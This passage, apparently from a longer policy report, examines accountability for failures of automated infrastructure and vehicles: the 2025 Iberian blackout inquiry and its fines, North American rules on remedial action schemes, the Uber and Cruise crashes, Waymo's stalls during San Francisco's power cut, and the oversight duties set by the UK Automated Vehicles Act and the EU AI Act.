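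These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Red Eléctrica mainly describes how the plants performed, while the companies describe how Red Eléctrica planned the day. Ten plants might have been enough if all of them had responded fully, but a cautious planner who knew that some plants often missed their targets would have scheduled more.

The regulator, the Comisión Nacional de los Mercados y la Competencia (CNMC), also had its own record to defend. In 2020 it had asked Red Eléctrica to propose new rules that included voltage control. Red Eléctrica sent a first proposal in 2021, and generating companies objected that they lacked the capabilities it required. After a pilot project, further consultations and a second proposal, CNMC approved a new procedure that allows renewable plants to regulate voltage. The approval came in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

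CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, denied that this delay had left a gap in the law. She told a parliamentary committee on 21 April 2026 that the existing procedure was binding and the available tools were sufficient, according to the transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house. She noted that the grid had run on the same resources for almost a year after the blackout, until the first plants began operating under the new procedure.

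This is fair evidence that the old tools could keep the grid stable, but Red Eléctrica ran the grid more cautiously after the blackout, with more gas-fired generation. El Món reports that the company estimates the cost of these extra operations at €666 million. If the old rules were sufficient only at that price, Fernández's argument puts more of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica's planning for 28 April. It also does not explain why the regulator took five years to approve a procedure that made more plants available for voltage control.

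### An inquiry that assigns no blame

The panel stated that its report did not allocate or imply liability or responsibility, and left those questions to national authorities. EU law gives such panels the technical task of finding the causes of a major grid incident and recommending improvements. American accident investigators work on a similar principle. For example, the NTSB studied the assumptions behind the 737 MAX without analysing the pilots' conduct.

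The usual argument for separating causes from blame is that people explain their mistakes more openly when the investigator cannot punish them. An inquiry that does not assign blame can also examine lawful decisions. Spain's wide voltage range broke no rule, so a court looking for offences might have ignored it. The panel could recommend that Spain adopt the normal European range.

Despite the promise of a blame-free inquiry, the panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies. For some plants, it could not establish why they had disconnected before the blackout, and their owners all said they had no fault records, according to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Some records may never have existed, but the companies also knew that CNMC, which was investigating, could read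 whatever the panel published, so they had little reason to volunteer damaging evidence. The panel has since recommended a permanent data-sharing framework, to avoid legal negotiations after each incident, and wants companies to be able to supply records within 24 hours.

Without those records, nobody can trace what each person contributed, which is the method Bovens considered fairest to individuals. An owner who kept no records is therefore better protected than one who accurately recorded a bad setting, unless owners are required to keep records and penalized if they don't.

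The panel was reasonably but not fully independent. Specialists from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led it, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also lists one member from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC. These four brought knowledge the panel needed, but the panel was investigating decisions their employers had made. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

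### The regulator's cases

CNMC opened its first 20 cases on 17 April 2026. According to El Món, five each are against the energy companies Naturgy, Iberdrola and Endesa, two are against the company that runs the Ascó and Vandellós nuclear plants, and one each is against Red Eléctrica, Repsol and Bahía de Bizkaia. CNMC alleges "very serious" breaches by Red Eléctrica in how it scheduled power plants, balanced the grid, shared information and instructed producers. It alleges "serious" breaches by the large generating companies.

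More cases followed a week later. Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings* gives a total of 35, but another article from the same outlet reports 35 new cases on top of the first 20. On 27 April, CNMC opened a case against Iberdrola alleging a very serious offense in its management of nuclear output, according to Ara's *New disciplinary file for "very serious" offense against Iberdrola* (2026). By December there were more than 60 cases, including three for alleged very serious offenses by Redeia, Iberdrola and a nuclear operating company.

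CNMC (2026) stated that the conduct under investigation did not in itself mean that the companies had caused the blackout. Some of the cases concern other days. The regulator found signs of long-running breaches, which it can punish without proving what they contributed to the blackout on 28 April. This makes the cases much easier to win. In the imaginary grid, a regulator could fine A, B and C for their settings without working out which of them mattered. But Spain may end up with dozens of penalties and no official finding about who was responsible for the blackout.

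The first proposed fines will be for minor breaches. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator, CNMC, had calculated them and was preparing to notify the companies. The amounts were not public, but the law caps fines at €600,000 for a minor breach and €60 million for the most serious. CNMC had reduced at least one case, against the company Huéneja, from serious to minor.

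Each case may last nine to eighteen months, depending on its gravity. CNMC expects to close about fifty in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Fernández told the parliamentary committee that CNMC's council or the energy ministry would decide each case, depending on its type. Neither is an ideal forum, because CNMC wrote part of the rules whose adequacy is in dispute, and the ministry belongs to a government that has published its own account of the blackout and has a stake in Redeia. Parliament cannot fine anyone, but a parliamentary committee of inquiry has also questioned the main parties. It called Redeia's president and CNMC's energy director in May 2026, according to the agenda published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026).

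In a separate decision in November 2026, CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for running the grid in 2025 by 84%, citing forecasting errors and increased use of gas plants to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Regulators have good reason to discourage waste, but the company has now lost money partly for using so many gas plants after the blackout, while it also faces a very serious case partly over how it scheduled power plants beforehand.

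The compensation claims are separate from the first fines and far larger. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve said in 2025 that they would claim €175 million and €50 million respectively, and large insurers also wanted to recover what they had paid to customers. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, notes that they had trouble working out whom to sue. Repsol, for example, is both a claimant and the subject of one of CNMC's cases.

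### How North America reviews automatic schemes

A North American rule requires a study of how remedial action schemes affect one another. These schemes detect a particular condition on the grid and respond automatically. For example, three power stations might depend on two lines to carry their power. If one line fails, a scheme disconnects one of the stations within a fraction of a second to keep the other line from overloading. Unlike an overvoltage relay, which protects its owner's equipment, a remedial action scheme protects the grid, often by disconnecting part of it.

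The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, sets out the duties in its standard PRC-012-2. The standard took effect in the United States in 2021.

| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service, changes its function or retires | The owner | Send the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area |
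| Normally within four months | The reliability coordinator | Review the scheme and report any problems, which the owner must resolve to obtain approval |
| At least every five years | The planning coordinator, which studies how the grid will develop | Check that the scheme still works and does not interact harmfully with other schemes, protection systems or controls |
| Normally within 120 days of the scheme operating, or failing to operate when it should | The owner | Analyse whether it responded to the right conditions, worked as designed and had any harmful effects |

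If a review or analysis finds a fault, the owner has six months to produce a plan for correcting it. Owners must also test their schemes periodically, and the reliability coordinator keeps a database of every scheme in its area. RAND has proposed that power companies report their use of AI, which would create a similar record for newer kinds of controller.

These duties stem partly from a blackout on 8 September 2011 that cut off about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and north-western Mexico. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC investigated it in *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012). A technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment, and a major line disconnected. Its power moved onto smaller lines and transformers to the north. Protection disconnected several of these because it was set only slightly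 above their normal ratings, which pushed the power onto other routes.

Two automatic schemes then made things worse. One disconnected generators in Mexico to relieve a line in California's Imperial Valley, so San Diego drew more of its power from the north. That flow soon exceeded the limit of the second scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, which separated San Diego from the northern grid. The city and its surroundings could not meet their own demand and lost power eleven minutes after the technician's mistake. The investigators found that nobody, including its owner, had studied how the San Onofre scheme would affect the reliability of the wider grid. The regional body had defined such schemes more narrowly than NERC did, so it had not reviewed some of them.

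After the 2011 blackout, investigators recommended that owners and overseers study all these schemes together and repeat the work periodically, which is close to what the rule now requires in its evaluation every five years. The rule also has roots in 2007, when FERC declined to approve earlier standards on such schemes because they left important details to regional bodies.

Investigators of the 2011 blackout also examined the bodies that oversaw the grid. In 2015 the regional overseer, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, agreed to a $16 million settlement with FERC, most of it to be spent on improving reliability. This was the largest penalty arising from the blackout, including those paid by owners of lines and power stations.

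### What the rule would have caught in Spain

Applied literally, PRC-012-2 would have covered almost nothing that failed on 28 April. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes protection that disconnects a single piece of equipment to save it from overvoltage, so the relays near Granada and Badajoz would not count. It also excludes ordinary generator controls and automatic load shedding based on frequency. Manually switched shunt reactors are not an automatic scheme, and rooftop solar panels are far too small to qualify.

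Some of these exclusions are sensible, because a coordinator can study a few dozen schemes one at a time but not the relays of several thousand plants. A general limit is more practical for those relays, and another NERC standard, PRC-024, specifies which voltages a generator's protection must tolerate and for how long. Spain had a similar limit, but plants violated it and nobody found out in time. The panel now recommends that grid companies check plant owners' settings.

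The most useful part of PRC-012-2 for Spain would have been the analysis after each operation. If any of the plants with low settings had disconnected on an earlier day of high voltage, an investigation within 120 days could have exposed the setting while the consequences were still small. The panel recommends a similar routine check after every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. Such checks work only if plants keep fault records, and many in Spain did not.

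Five-yearly studies of how automatic systems interact would have helped less, because the Spanish grid was changing too fast. Fernández told the parliamentary committee that the system of 2026 was unlike the one even two years earlier. A study from 2020 would have described a grid with far fewer solar plants, and might have found that their fixed-ratio controls did little harm. A rule for such a grid would need to require a new study whenever a technology's share passes some threshold, as well as at fixed intervals.

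A study would not have been enough either if nobody had to act on it. Red Eléctrica and CNMC had been working on better voltage control since 2020, so they already knew the old arrangement needed replacing. Under PRC-012-2, a coordinator has four months to answer an owner, and an owner has six months to plan a correction. Rewriting a national procedure is a much bigger job than reviewing one scheme, and the generating companies' objections deserved an answer. But while they argued, Red Eléctrica, the companies and CNMC had no comparable deadline for agreeing on interim precautions, such as a lower voltage ceiling or more conventional plants on sunny days.

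## Driverless cars: moving legal responsibility from the driver to the company

After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, prosecutors charged only the employee whose job was to watch the car. Britain has since passed a law that makes companies responsible for how their automated cars drive.

### What the test car detected

The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

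| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
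| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It then treated her as stationary, or assumed that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people to do that.

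### Safeguards that depended on the driver

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms might make it brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car made no sound when it began. After the second passed, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. If braking could only soften the impact, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

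The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what braking could still have achieved. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph. Its brakes could have stopped it in about 21 metres if they had reached full strength at once. Uber's software could use only about three-quarters of that strength, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. The software also had to increase the braking gradually, so the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have made little difference. The limits on braking mattered more, and recognising her path a few seconds earlier would have mattered most.

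The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months of the crash, which suggests that it could have done so beforehand.

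Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. Uber then removed the second employee and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, Uber relied on a person to catch the automatic system's mistakes while making that person's job harder.

### What the NTSB found about the driver and Uber

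The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

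Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. Even by her lawyers' later account, she was looking away from the road, reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone (Newsday, 2023).

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. In less than a year, occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against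 using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez.

The public had almost no part in the deliberation before the tests. Arizona's governor had allowed them by executive order, and the state did not require Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would manage inattentive drivers. The NTSB counted the state's weak oversight as another contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly influenced by drugs.

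### Why only the driver was convicted

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). That county's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the first county and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

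Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

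Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can properly judge the decision about Uber. One likely factor is that the case against Vasquez was much easier to prove. She had a clear duty, and a camera had recorded her neglecting it. Uber's failings were spread across decisions about software, staffing and supervision, and each had an ordinary technical or business explanation. Prosecutors would have had to show that these failings together amounted to a crime by the company.

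Uber faced other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and according to Fortune (2019), the company settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in the state. The NTSB's report is the fullest public account of what went wrong, but it could not lead directly to a penalty, and US law bars such reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### The moral crumple zone

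*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can protect a technical system much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over it, and the system keeps its good reputation. The designers and managers who shaped the operator's task receive less attention.

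Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from accidents such as Three Mile Island, where early news reports focused on the operators' mistakes. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it thoroughly. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

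The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Within days, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, but they could not show the decisions to discard Herzberg's earlier positions or to remove the second employee.

However, Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated car fails. That is a fair question about the last second, but an attentive driver would have had longer. Research on vigilance does not excuse her either. It explains why people gradually stop noticing things when they try to monitor a reliable machine, but she seems to have been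 watching something else that she had brought with her.

The same research does count heavily against Uber, because it had been available for decades and Uber's own checks had shown that some drivers used their phones. The company could foresee that a driver alone at night, on a route she had already completed 73 times, might stop paying attention. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but it seems unfair that hers was the only conviction. Convicting her also did nothing to fix the software or the staffing, which Uber fixed itself by restoring the second employee, keeping Volvo's automatic braking system switched on and adding a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

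### Cruise and the duty to tell regulators the truth

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

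Pulling over is normally the safe response to a minor collision. A human driver would probably have known the woman was under the car, or would at least have got out to look.

The penalties mostly concerned what Cruise said about the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator had left out the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had let it "speak for itself" without mentioning the dragging.

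In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. Prosecutors deferred that charge, as they had with Boeing. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

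Punishing a company for a misleading report is practical because prosecutors can compare the report with the video and do not have to prove that a piece of software was negligent. Regulators also depend on such reports, because the company holds nearly all the data about how its cars behave. But a duty to report honestly does not make a bad design safe. If Cruise had described the dragging accurately on the first day, the woman's injuries would have been the same, and regulators would still have had to decide whether to allow the cars on the road.

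### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who will be legally responsible for an automated car. The government must first authorise the car, which has to pass a "self-driving test". To pass, the car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without needing someone to watch the road and be ready to step in immediately, as Uber expected Vasquez to do.

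Ministers must also publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The authorisation must specify how the self-driving feature is switched on and off, and where and in what conditions it may operate.

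The Act divides the duties that now fall on a driver.

| Role | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that puts the car forward, such as its manufacturer or software developer | The way the car drives, and keeping it up to the self-driving test |
| User in charge | A person in the car who could take control but is not driving | Matters other than the driving, and taking over when the car properly asks |
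| Licensed operator | A company overseeing journeys that have no user in charge | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |

The law firm SHMA notes that every authorised car must have a self-driving entity, which a public register will identify. A victim or an inspector will therefore know which company to question first, even if a dozen suppliers contributed to the car. Companies that break the rules can face fines, orders to put things right, and the suspension or loss of their authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame.

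The user in charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light while someone in the driver's seat reads a book, that person is not guilty of running it. This immunity has exceptions, such as using an automated car that is in a dangerous state, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set period. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need time to understand the traffic, so the length of this period will largely determine how fair the rule is.

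The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it applies only to the user of an authorised car and Uber's was still a prototype. A safety driver testing a prototype in Britain would still be responsible for watching it, so the Act leaves this moral crumple zone largely in place. To reduce it, regulators would have to control how companies run their tests, including how long one person may monitor a car alone.

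The Act addresses the problem that arose at Cruise. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it should have provided. This also applies while it is seeking authorisation. Ashfords points out that the offence becomes more serious if the false information leads to a death or serious injury. Each company must nominate an individual responsible for the information it supplies, and that person can be criminally liable as well as the company.

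A nominated individual might have helped at Boeing, because the role gives someone in the company a strong personal reason to ask the engineers awkward questions. But nominees sign for data that hundreds of colleagues produced, so they could end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over. This will depend on how much authority companies give them to delay a submission they don't trust.

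None of this has been tested on a real accident, because most of the system is not yet running. In September 2026 Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare that the government was aiming to implement the system fully in 2027. The government still had to pass detailed regulations and set up the authorisation and licensing systems. In 2025 it had announced that small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses could start in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

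### The San Francisco power cut

People are still involved in running driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, employs remote staff who respond to requests for help from cars in confusing situations. They give advice but do not normally steer. On an ordinary day, a few people can assist many cars because only a few cars need help at any moment.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

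Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. The company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stayed stopped in the road until they received a response. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its operations were smaller, and said that it would now send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

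This explanation is plausible, and in giving it Waymo admitted that it had outgrown its own safeguard. Waymo added that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. With 1,500 stalled cars, that is roughly one stalled car for every five successful crossings. The comparison is crude because one figure counts cars and the other counts crossings, but it suggests that stalling was fairly common.

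Poor mobile connections may also have delayed the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, which cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo's figures do not show how many cars waited because of a poor connection and how many because no staff were free. Hiring more staff would help only the second group.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because stopping to request help is sensible for a single car that can't determine how to proceed. But somebody also decided how often the cars should request help, how many people would answer and when to take the fleet off the road, and those decisions determined how hundreds of such cars would behave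 together.

### When many cars need help at once

This kind of oversight can break down quickly. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 1,000 cars and has ten remote employees, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request and so can handle 1,200 an hour between them. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours of driving, which keeps about four employees busy. During a power cut, each car asks every 15 minutes of driving, which adds up to 4,000 requests an hour, more than three times what the employees can handle.

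The ten employees now need 50 minutes to answer one request from every car. Each car drives for 15 of those minutes and waits in the road for the other 35, so about 700 of the 1,000 cars are stuck at any moment.

| Invented case | Remote employees | Driving time between requests | Cars stuck at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 2 hours | About 4 |
| Power cut | 10 | 15 minutes | About 700 |
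| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | 15 minutes | About 400 |
| Power cut, cars ask half as often | 10 | 30 minutes | About 400 |
| Power cut, cars ask a quarter as often | 10 | 1 hour | About 10 |

When requests became eight times as frequent, the number of stuck cars rose from about four to 700. The system works well until requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, then fails abruptly. A good record on normal days is therefore weak evidence that it will perform well in an emergency.

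The last row shows that Waymo's plan to reduce the number of requests would clear the roads more effectively than doubling the staff. But cars send confirmation requests because they might be wrong. If the company reduces requests by making the cars better at judging dark junctions, safety need not suffer. If the cars only send fewer requests without judging any better, fewer will stall but the risk of collisions will rise, much like the operator who overrides less often and misses more faults.

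The example also leaves out how the cars affect one another. Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observes that someone may have to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. An employee who correctly tells one car to go may send it into a junction that three others have blocked. Somebody needs to see the whole street and have the authority to stop sending cars there.

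City officials had trouble reaching anyone with that authority. The emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had overloaded the hotline and the staff who back up the cars at the same time. Meanwhile, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive, including about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports.

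At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors asked Waymo for firm commitments. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. He also would not commit to linking the cars' software to the emergency services' "avoid the area" notices, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended. The supervisors could not withdraw Waymo's permits, because California licenses robotaxis at state level.

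Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Britain could do this through its licensing of operators, since the licence holder will be responsible for dealing with problems during a journey. A regulator could ask each applicant how many simultaneous requests its staff can answer, and what the cars do when nobody replies. It could then require a drill in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once and some cars lose their connection.

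## The EU AI Act and other laws on AI in critical infrastructure

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act covers one technology and requires a company to answer for how each car drives. The European Union's AI Act instead sets common rules for "high-risk" AI in fields as different as recruitment, policing and water supply. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If Yokogawa sold a learned controller to a European water company, Yokogawa would be the provider and the water company the deployer. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main rules for infrastructure will not apply until 2 December 2027.

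### Which systems the Act covers

The Act classifies AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55 in the Act's preamble, this is because a failure could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output. This excludes many of the controllers that run dangerous equipment, because they only follow rules written by people. The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025 and the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier would not count. Chemical plants are not on the Act's infrastructure list, although the Act may cover AI built into some of their equipment. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, which are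 due to include similar AI requirements later.

The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the category further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, helps run one of the listed services, and is deployed by a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has designated under a separate EU law. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. A deployer does not have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated, so outsiders may find it hard to work out who has to comply.

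A designated road authority might install an AI system that watches traffic and changes the traffic lights. The system's commands would directly affect whether vehicles collide. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for companies, lists such a system as high-risk.

The Commission does not consider an AI system high-risk when a designated power company uses it to forecast demand, because the forecast helps planners while separate equipment keeps the grid safe. It takes the same view of software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand at 15-minute intervals. It accepts that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link between the error and the harm too indirect. This seems too lenient after the Iberian blackout, in which one important decision was a morning assessment that the grid did not need another conventional plant.

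The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile, because the same product could in practice fit two that are classified differently. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only "enriches" the decision.

A third example is software that warns a control room of possible power cuts. The Commission leaves it out partly because a false warning would not cause a power cut. But operators who rely on the warnings may assume all is well when none appears, and a missed warning could then do real harm.

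### Learned controllers and the new definition

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, the text of which is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for efficiency, convenience or automation unrelated to safety are not safety components. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose.

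This last rule matters for learned controllers because companies usually install them to save energy. For example, a provider might sell a controller for the pumps that fill a town's drinking-water tank purely as an energy saver. If a fault in the controller could leave a hospital without water, it is still a safety component.

If an independent protection system would restart the pumps, the provider could argue that the controller's failure alone endangers nobody. Similarly, the Commission excludes AI that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because existing safety systems keep working independently. This gives companies a good incentive to install separate protection. But protection systems sometimes fail, and the Act does not specify how reliable one must be before the controller stops counting as dangerous. The provider, which has a commercial interest in the answer, makes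 that judgement first.

### Designing for oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the system must enable the people in charge, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
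- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop it in a safe state.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that suitable oversight measures include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. An authority limit on a valve could therefore help a provider comply.

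The article does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene or how many faults they should catch. If a fault gives crossing traffic green lights at the same time, cars may collide within seconds, and someone watching a hundred junctions will probably be too late. A simple device that blocks conflicting green lights would protect drivers far better than a stop button. The Act leaves the provider to decide which of the two makes oversight "effective".

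A "safe state" is also harder to define for infrastructure than for a factory robot. The Maeslant barrier has no position that is always safe, and stopping a controller that balances a power grid could cause the blackout the controller was meant to prevent. For such systems, the stop button has to start a tested fallback.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and the provider's duty is to make people aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In the space-capsule experiment, 43% of the students who used the software accepted its false diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Operator fatigue and poor staffing on night shifts, for example, are mainly problems for the deployer.

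The EDPS also notes that people often expect an automated system to hand over control when it meets an unusual situation. In practice, a system may detect uncertainty and carry on because it has no way to signal that it needs human intervention. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt the system, but does not expressly require the system to alert anyone when conditions exceed its abilities.

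### Assigning competent people

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell workers' representatives before using it in the workplace.

The article sets no measure for any of the four qualities. A European water company can decide for itself when its staff know enough to oversee an AI system, whereas an American reactor operator has to pass an examination that the regulator sets or approves. The article also sets no limit on how many systems one person may watch, and the deployer remains free to organise its own staff.

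Splitting the duties between provider and deployer could repeat part of what went wrong with the 737 MAX. A provider might design its alarms for an operator who responds within a minute, while the deployer gives that operator three other jobs. Each could reasonably claim to have done its part. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires them to jointly test the finished arrangement with real operators and simulated faults.

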